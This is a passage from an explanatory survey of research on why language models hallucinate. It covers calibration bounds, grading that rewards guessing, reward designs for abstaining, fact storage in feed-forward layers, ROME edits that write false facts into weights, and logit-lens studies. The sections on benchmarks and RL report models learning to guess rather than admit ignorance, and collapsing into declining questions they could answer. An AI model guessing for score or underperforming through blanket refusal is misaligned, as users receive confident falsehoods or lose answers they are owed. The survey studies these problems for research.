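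The proof treats a model as a probability distribution over whole strings, so it does not rely on word-by-word generation. Kalai and Vempala add that training on next tokens and training on whole documents minimise the same quantity. However, they do not account for the amount of computation required, which mattered in the snowballing experiments.

### The earlier bound and its successor

Kalai and Vempala's own theorem came first and covers a simpler case, with no prompts, no "I don't know" and at most one fact per document. For n documents, with at least 99% probability,

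hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 · |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7 / √n

where MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. It assumes that, on average, facts missing from the corpus are all equally probable.

People who cite the theorem in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" often leave out that it doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. If half of all posts about someone's lunch appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should be expected to invent about half of the lunches it describes. But references to published articles usually appear many times, on authors' websites, in indexes and in other papers, so the theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Invented references are still among the best-known hallucinations, and one set of false legal citations led to a $5,000 fine for the lawyers who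 filed them. The theorem gives no reason for arithmetic errors either, since a model can learn the rules. These mistakes need other explanations, such as a network too small to store every title.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate, g(U), as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data, where U is the set of all such statements. If at most K statements in the world are true, then with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate g(H) satisfies

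g(H) ≥ g(U) / (K + 1)

If a model spreads its probability thinly over new statements, most of it goes to false ones, because they far outnumber the true ones. The model can instead concentrate on a few new statements, but it will probably choose false ones because it has no way to identify which are true. A second bound is usually much stronger. With 1,000 true statements and a billion unseen ones, it implies with 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the probability a model gives to new statements goes to false ones. In this framework, giving up calibration helps only if the model stops saying anything new. More data alone does not help either. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound left open the possibility that it would, because the bound became too weak as the corpus grew.

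These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A corpus that gives Anna's birth year as 1950 and Ben's as 1960 supports the new statement that Anna is older than Ben, but the assumption makes this no more likely than the reverse. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework, which they take from Kalai and Vempala, does not define truth by meaning. In this framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the corpus could produce, so a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

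Their experiment has a similar limitation. They trained small models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges then decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate, but the judges did not assess whether the claims in the text were true. The theorem is best read as a result about facts that cannot be inferred. It strengthens the earlier work on such facts, but does not show that models fail whenever they go beyond their training text.

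### Post-training and calibration

Post-training at least partly replaces the cross-entropy objective with rewards for good replies, so the argument for a small δ no longer applies. The usual illustration is a pair of charts OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. They compare the probability the model assigned to options A to D on a multiple-choice exam with how often those options were right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

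Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a trade-off in which post-training lowers the hallucination rate but worsens calibration. That fits their theorem, but the charts are weak evidence for it. The charts cover only one old model, and they measure its confidence in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions, which Kalai and Vempala distinguish from the calibration of generated text in their proof.

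Post-training can lower the rate of false statements, but assistants still make many of them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade assistants. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points if it guesses and gets zero if it admits ignorance. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

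They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. With a probability c of being right, the expected score of an answer is

c − (1 − c) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At 30% confidence, the targets work out as follows.

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
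|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | "I don't know" |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some. They also compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

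| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors as the newer model. When o4-mini answered, it was right about 24% of the time, against 46% for the newer model. Accuracy alone can therefore hide a large difference in reliability. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show that benchmarks caused o4-mini to guess. Experiments that change only the reward are better evidence of what causes guessing.

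### Rewarding correctness, or rewarding silence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. For factual questions, the grader compares each answer with a stored reference answer. This is an outside comparison in the sense defined earlier, but it happens during training and afterwards affects the output only through the changed weights. If the reference answers gave Sydney as Australia's capital, the same method would train the model to say so.

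In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the reward. The right-or-wrong version gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way version gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training method, GRPO, calculates an "advantage" for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training favours or discourages that answer. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, both score −1 under the right-or-wrong reward, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the difference. If the group also contains a correct answer, training discourages the abstention along with the errors, so this reward never favours abstaining. Under the three-way reward,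 the abstention in the two-answer group has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

Wei and colleagues compared both rewards with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. One supervised method, R-Tuning, trained the model to answer "I don't know" to every question it had failed in all of 256 attempts. The table shows averages over four question sets for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and no access to documents. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers.

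| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised, reference answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Supervised, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

As Kalai and colleagues would predict, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy by almost five points, eliminated abstentions and increased wrong answers by ten points. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half but lowered accuracy by about one point. When the model also received retrieved documents, the three-way reward cut wrong answers on CRAG, one of the four question sets, from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

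R-Tuning and the three-way reward both made the model decline nearly half of the questions. With R-Tuning, 37% of the answers it gave were right, about the same as the 38% before training, so on these averages its refusals were no better than random. With the three-way reward, 60% of its answers were right. Part of that increase could come from declining most questions in the hardest set, but within CRAG alone the figure rose from 47% to 70%. The trained model must therefore compute something that correlates with whether its answer would be right. This could be a signal about its own knowledge or a feature of the question, such as an obscure name, and the scores don't show which.

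Developers choose how much to reward a model for declining to answer, and that choice affects how the assistant behaves. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can considerably reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

The three-way reward can also go wrong. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training. While a model is still weak, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions get the higher reward. The model learns to decline before it has learned to answer, and may not recover. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, sets the reward for each question separately. If the model's estimated chance of success on a question is p, the reward for declining is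 about 1 − p, so attempting an answer has the higher expected reward only when p is above one half. The method also adds a penalty when the model starts to decline too often.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically how such a collapse can happen. If a wrong answer loses λ points, the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues, solved for the confidence threshold instead of the penalty. But training changes the model's policy gradually. If the model answers with probability σ, every training step that changes σ includes the factor σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time.

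If answering everything loses points on average, and the decision to answer depends on features that many questions share, training lowers σ for all questions, including those the model can answer. Developers normally add a term that pulls a model back towards its starting version, but the same factor multiplies that pull, so it weakens too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, the score for never answering, which looks like progress on a chart. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-weight model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve.

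Che and colleagues also find that training may not apply the penalty developers set. When answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of that answer's reward. A penalty of 4.5, which should make the model answer only above 82% confidence, then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%.

Their proofs rely on a simplified model of the decision to answer, and they say that the version covering whole texts does not apply to an ordinary transformer. The collapse is also not inevitable. The Llama model of Wei and colleagues was right on well under half of the test questions, so answering all of them would have lost points, but under the three-way reward it kept nearly all its correct answers.

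As a remedy, Che and colleagues have the model answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The report earns

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is a form of the Brier score, and honesty maximises it. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if it reports 0.3, and only 0.43 if it reports 0.9. A separate reward for correct answers is needed too, because a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of zero would otherwise earn full marks. After training, a developer picks a threshold, and the program withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below it. In their language-model experiments, this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered, all at once.

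## How stored associations raise a token's score, true or false

Anything a model has learned about Canberra or somebody's birthday must be in its weights, whatever reward developers choose. Researchers have traced how the weights of small open models raise the score of a particular answer. The same process can produce both true and false answers.

### Neurons as stored associations

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested the interpretation of these layers as a memory, in which each neuron adds its value vector w_u to the residual stream in proportion to its activation n_u. In the model they studied, the activation was

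n_u = max(0, x · k_u)

where x is the layer's input and k_u is the neuron's key vector, so a neuron whose key doesn't match the input adds nothing.

To find out what the keys match, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and picked 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Lower layers mostly matched wording and upper layers mostly matched topics. The students saw only the strongest activations, so their labels are little evidence of what a neuron does when it is weakly active.

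The researchers then applied the unembedding matrix to each value vector to find its highest-scoring token. In layers 1 to 10, this was almost never the token that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. The values therefore carry some information about the next token, but few neurons simply pair a pattern with a word. A typical passage activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's highest-scoring token was not the highest-scoring token for any single neuron. The prediction comes from adding up many small contributions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the feed-forward layer in these terms.

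A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this memory can favour a false answer. Suppose a neuron responds to text about Barack Obama, and its value vector has a dot product of 0.8 with the unembedding vector of "Chicago" and 0.3 with that of "Honolulu". If its activation is 3, and we ignore normalisation, it adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the logit of "Chicago" and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to that of "Honolulu". The difference of 1.5 multiplies the probability of "Chicago" relative to "Honolulu" by about 4.5. The same activation favours the true answer after "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" but a false one after "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

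Other neurons can reverse the result. Suppose a second neuron responds to Obama's name together with a mention of birth, and its dot products are 0.1 for "Chicago" and 1.2 for "Honolulu". With an activation of 2, it brings the totals to 2.6 for "Chicago" and 3.3 for "Honolulu", so the correct token leads by 0.7, a difference known as the selection margin. With an activation of 1, the totals are 2.5 and 2.1, and "Chicago" scores higher. The second neuron corrects the answer only by adding a competing association, so if the training text had often repeated a false birthplace, a similar neuron could have promoted the false birthplace instead.

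### From the subject to the answer

The example puts both neurons at the last position, where they affect the logits directly. In practice, much of the processing happens earlier in the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced it in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly (here with "Apple"). They describe three steps of this processing.

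At the last token of a subject's name, early feed-forward layers add information associated with the subject. By layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the logit lens showed "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" among the top tokens for "Iron Man". The share of the top 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words, rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

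This measure tests whether a word is related to the subject, but a related word can still be a wrong answer. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

Attention then carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last position, and information about the subject follows in later layers. The researchers established this order by blocking the last position from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject at somewhat later layers lowered it by up to 60%.

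Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention output of at least one layer already ranked the model's eventual answer first. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than copy its top token. For about 30% of these extractions, a head's own matrix linked the subject to the answer, so attention weights also store associations. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers are the main store in GPT-type models, but that associations are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models.

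Geva and colleagues note that the logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers, and that blocking attention at some layers cannot remove information that has already moved between token positions at earlier layers. Because they studied only correct answers, their experiments cannot show whether a model produces false answers the same way.

### Writing a false association into the weights

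One way to test this is to put a falsehood into a model's weights and see how its output changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* while trying to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" begins with a method called causal tracing. The researchers ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring the saved activations at a single place each time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of these points.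 At that same token, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers brought back at most 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back at most 1.6.

This suggested that changing a middle feed-forward layer might change the fact. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the layer's second matrix W as a table that turns a key k into a value Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed a key k* by averaging the neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle" over a set of short texts. They then used an optimiser to search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". The edited matrix is

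W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

Multiplying the updated matrix by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the Space Needle's key now retrieves the value for Paris. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it in the formula changes other stored values as little as possible.

The researchers built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts, to test ROME. The table gives the results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL.

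| Share of cases in which | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer beats the true one on the edited prompt | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| The false answer beats the true one on reworded prompts | 24.7% | 96.4% |
| The true answer still wins for similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% |

The edited models also produced claims that fitted the false fact but were not part of the edit. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician, the physician Joseph Lister". Given the opening "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", it added that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine".

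ROME changed one matrix in one of 48 layers. The other weights kept whatever they held about Curie's work in physics, but the model still called him a physician. This is strong evidence against a built-in check that compares each claim with everything else the model has stored. It is weaker evidence against a faint internal signal for truth, because the optimiser searched for a value that would make the model give the false answer and may have overpowered such a signal.

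The edited model's text was mostly fluent, but fifteen volunteers tended to find it somewhat less fluent than text from a model edited by a simpler method. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues later measured the damage in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), using perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

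### What a successful edit says about storage

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that middle feed-forward layers store facts. If so, an edit should work best at the layer where causal tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

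ROME edits achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the causal tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others. If so, a successful edit shows where a change can control the answer, but not where the model stored the original fact. They still consider causal tracing informative about which activations carry a fact during a run.

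Holmov and colleagues found that the original fact often survives an edit. They studied ROME and MEMIT, a related method that edits many facts at once, in three models. For each combination of method and model, they trained a single mask, a fixed pattern that sets some entries of the edited matrix to zero, and tested it on edits not used in training. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the entries made the original answer more probable than the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases. Because the same mask worked for many different facts, it could not have supplied the original answers itself, so the rest of the model must still have held them.

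According to their analysis, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and attention heads in later layers give it too much weight. When they applied the mask before editing, the edit success rate fell from 98% to 38%. An edited model therefore often holds both the old and new associations and states whichever influences the logits more. This helps explain why edits can be fragile. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that edited facts often fail to carry over to related questions, or are replaced by the earlier answer under interference.

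### Errors that resemble recall

Edits are artificial, and an amplified signal may not resemble a misconception that a model absorbed from its training text. Cheang and colleagues studied errors that models made without any editing, and divided them into two kinds. An associated hallucination relies on a strong learned link with the subject, as when a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace because the two names so often appear together. An unassociated hallucination has little to do with the subject, as when a model that knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston supplies "Portland" as her birthplace. (Cheang and colleagues contrast the Obama error with the supposedly true statement that he studied in Chicago. He taught there, but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the example is itself a plausible association that happens to be false.)

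The data consisted of 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, drawn from the public database Wikidata. Two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, generated answers with greedy decoding.

For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If P is the original distribution, Q the distribution after blocking and M the average of the two, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

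JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log(P(w) / M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log(Q(w) / M(w))

with both sums over all tokens w. It is zero when blocking changes nothing and reaches its maximum, log 2, when the two distributions have no token in common. The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated, and the rest as unassociated.

| Answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
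| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors, but a lower threshold would raise that share. The threshold is an average, so some correct answers must fall below it too, and an error that depended on its subject as much as those answers did would count as unassociated.

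The researchers then intervened layer by layer, corrupting the subject's vectors, blocking attention from the last position to the subject, and corrupting the vectors at the last position. The layers that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors, but interventions on the subject affected unassociated errors much less.

Part of this result is circular. Cheang and colleagues had sorted the errors by how much blocking attention changed them, so associated errors were bound to depend on attention to the subject. The researchers acknowledge this and present the other two interventions as independent checks. But the intervention on the subject's vectors is not fully independent. In prompts of the form "The name of the father of [subject] is", only the last token comes after the subject, so the subject can affect the answer only through that token's attention to it. If blocking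 that attention changes the answer little, corrupting the subject's vectors should also change it little.

Measurements made without any intervention are better evidence. In Llama, the subject's vectors were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. These vectors form before attention carries anything to the last position, so the sorting did not directly determine their length. The researchers also used a measure from outside the model, monthly Wikipedia page views, to estimate how often a person appears in training text. They divided the subjects into three groups by page views, and Llama's answers for the least and most popular groups were as follows.

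| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular people and 29% for the most popular. When a name appears often in training data, the model has more true associations to recall, but also more misleading ones. If users mostly ask about well-known people, associated errors will be more common in everyday use than in the test, where their share was 16%.

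### Detecting the two kinds of error

If associated errors arise in the same way as correct answers, they should be hard to detect from inside the model. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tested two simpler signals, the probability of the answer token and the popularity of the subject. The scores below are AUROC values, the chance that a detector rates a random error as more likely to be wrong than a random correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

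| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last position's vector | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors and from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. Popularity alone, which can be measured without access to the model's internals, scored 0.87 on unassociated errors. Much of what the probes detected in those errors may therefore be the person's obscurity.

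The best probe on associated errors had an AUROC of 0.69, which was clearly better than chance but of little practical use. At a standard cut-off, it caught 60% of the errors and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers. Asking repeatedly, which exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Kalai's birthday, also worked less well on associated errors. Comparing five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 gave Llama an AUROC of 0.62 on associated errors and 0.84 on unassociated ones.

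The sorting affects these scores too. Blocking attention can shift a distribution a lot if most of its probability is on one name, and usually less if the probability is spread over many names. The test therefore tends to classify confident errors as associated, which helps explain why token probability fails on them. But sorting by dependence on the subject would not remove a separate truth signal if the model had a strong one. The probes detected only a weak one, at least for these four kinds of fact in two base models. Experiments that look for truth directions, which separate true statements from false ones in the activations, test for such a signal more directly.

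The researchers also tried to teach the models to decline to answer. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly, paired with refusals, and 1,000 it had answered correctly, paired with its original answers. When the wrong answers were all unassociated errors, the tuned model declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It also declined 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it could not distinguish these two groups. When the wrong answers were all associated errors, the tuned model declined only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors.

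Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the vectors at the last position. For unassociated errors, little information about the subject reaches that position, so the vectors stay similar and training can link their shared features to a refusal. For associated errors, the vector shifts in a direction specific to each subject, as it does for correct answers. Some models appear to decline when a name is unfamiliar, with the help of internal features for known entities. Such a model would avoid many guesses about obscure people but still repeat popular mistakes about famous ones.

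## When the right answer is readable inside but another token wins

When a model names the wrong city, the right one may still have scored well in the middle layers. Researchers have found many such cases in small open models, where the right answer stands out from comparable names in those layers but another token has the highest logit at the end.

### How a prediction forms across the layers

The logit lens can follow a prediction from layer to layer, but it works poorly in the early ones because it assumes that the vector already has the format the output step expects, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, therefore used the tuned lens, which first adjusts the vector h_l from layer l with a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l:

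score of w at layer l = LN(A_l h_l + b_l) · u_w

LN is the model's final normalisation. Training adjusts A_l and b_l so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible.

Gupta and colleagues ran four open models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common in the corpus more than 75% of the time. Those ten tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions, and by the last layer other tokens had replaced about 80% of the early top tokens. A very common word is the safest guess before attention has gathered much context. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

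The tuned lens might have created this pattern, because common tokens dominate its training. To test this, the researchers retrained it after cutting the weight of "the" by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. But any tool trained to predict the final output will favour common words when a vector contains little information, so the result may reflect how little information the early vectors contain rather than a guess the model makes. With the plain logit lens, most of the top tokens in the early layers were rare.

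Factual answers emerge in later layers than function words. In Pythia-6.9B, a word such as "the" first became the top-ranked token at around layer 5 on average, and a one-token answer to a factual question at around layer 15. When the answer had three tokens, like "New York City", the first token became top-ranked at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict once the first is in the text.

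Those figures cover only correct answers. In wrong answers, the first token again took more layers than the last, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work in which correct and incorrect predictions followed similar confidence curves across the layers. A token's rise through the layers is therefore of little use for judging whether the answer is true.

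### When late layers override a correct prediction

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied cases in which a language model's late layers make its answer worse. They call this overthinking, a term from a 2018 paper by Kaya and colleagues. They asked 11 models to classify short texts, for instance by sentiment, after showing them up to 40 labeled examples. In some prompts, every example had a wrong label, and the same class always got the same wrong label. They used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer.

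In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at "critical layers", which for GPT-J came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets. With wrong examples, zeroing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. With correct examples, it lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The gain with wrong examples was only 2.7 percentage points for GPT-2 XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX.

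The cause was mainly attention. Some late heads attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and raised the logits of those labels. Halawi and colleagues used a toy task to pick five such heads in GPT-J. On average, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. Switching them off on 14 real datasets closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones, while switching off five random heads barely helped.

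This is causal evidence that a model can compute a better answer than the one it gives. But the prompt contained up to 40 examples of the error, and copying their pattern is a reasonable way to predict how such a text continues, so the result doesn't show that late layers generally suppress the truth. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted a fact they had memorised. A model's preference between the two answers was readable with the logit lens mainly in the late layers. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points.

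### Read, write and the selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the same kind of gap in ordinary factual questions, with no false examples in the prompt. They tested whether a tool could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers (*read*) and whether that token ranked first at the end (*write*). They counted only tokens that contain a letter or digit, which excludes line breaks.

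Write depends on the selection margin. If a is the right token, b its strongest rival and h the normalised final vector, the margin is

m = z_a − z_b = h · (u_a − u_b)

The right token wins when m is above zero. To separate the effect of the particular question from a general preference, Ruscio and Thompson take the average of h over all their test prompts, written h̄, and split the margin in two:

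m = h̄ · (u_a − u_b) + (h − h̄) · (u_a − u_b)

The first term is the baseline, a's lead over b after an average prompt. The second is what this prompt adds. Suppose the baseline for "Canberra" against "Sydney" is −1.2 and the question about Australia's capital adds 0.4. The margin is then −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8. The prompt shifts the margin toward the right answer, but "Sydney" is still about 2.2 times as probable as "Canberra".

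Ruscio and Thompson tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 500 questions each from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They then repeated the study on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Each prompt began with three solved examples, and the models answered with greedy decoding. The eight main models got between 14% and 28% of the answers right. A failure here means that the right first token did not rank first.

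### How many failures are readable

A vector that encodes only "some capital city" would raise the scores of "Canberra", "Ottawa" and "Lima" alike. To rule out such cases, the researchers compared the right token with decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind. They took each token's highest score between 40% and 90% of the way through the layers. A failure counted as readable only if the right token scored higher than every decoy.

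They calculated these scores with the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, and a probe trained on other PopQA questions. As a control, they trained the same probe with a randomly chosen candidate marked as the right answer. The table gives the share of failures in which the right answer was readable with each tool.

| Tool | Eight main models | Five Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% | 26.8–33.4% |
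| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5% | 33.6–40.7% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% | 25.1–27.7% |
| Probe with random labels | 10.0–14.9% | 11.5–13.5% |

The trained probe clearly beat its control in every model, but the tools often disagreed about which failures were readable. In the main models, all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so whether an answer counts as "readable" depends partly on the tool.

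A probe trained on true labels can also learn which answers are common for a kind of question, such as "politician" for questions about occupations, but the control probe, trained on random labels, cannot. Some of the first probe's advantage could therefore come from knowing the common answers and not from information about the person in the question. Ruscio and Thompson note that they did not shuffle the right answers among the facts, which would have been a stricter test.

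### Raising the right answer's score

Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final vector to see what it would take for the right token to win. They define a token's support as û_a · h, where û_a is the token's unembedding vector scaled to length one. Their main edit sets this support to a target T:

h_new = h + (T − û_a · h) û_a

T is the median support among the questions that the same model answered correctly. In the invented model with logits of 4.1 for "Canberra" and 4.6 for "Sydney", support equals the logit if both unembedding vectors have length one and are at right angles. With T = 5.5, the edit would then raise "Canberra" to 5.5, and it would win. If "Sydney" had a logit of 6, it would stay ahead.

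In the eight main models, this edit put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures. A random change of the same size did so in less than 1%. Setting the rival's support to the level typical of rivals in successful answers put the right token first in only 3% to 8%. This suggests that the right answer usually had too little support and an unusually strong rival was rarely the main obstacle.

The success rate depends on the target, T. With T at the 25th percentile of successful answers, the edit worked in 32% to 82% of failures, and at the 75th percentile it worked in 94% to 98%. Any token will win if its score rises far enough, but these answers usually needed only an ordinary level of support. The researchers could also calculate from the unedited vector whether the rival would stay ahead after the edit. They predicted this for 7% to 16% of failures in the main models, and none of those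 recovered.

Results varied more in the Qwen3 family.

| Qwen3 model | Right first token after the edit | Rival predicted to stay ahead | Full answer right after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 47.0% | 50.7% | 20.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 56.9% | 42.8% | 22.1% |
| 4 billion | 75.1% | 24.4% | 34.4% |
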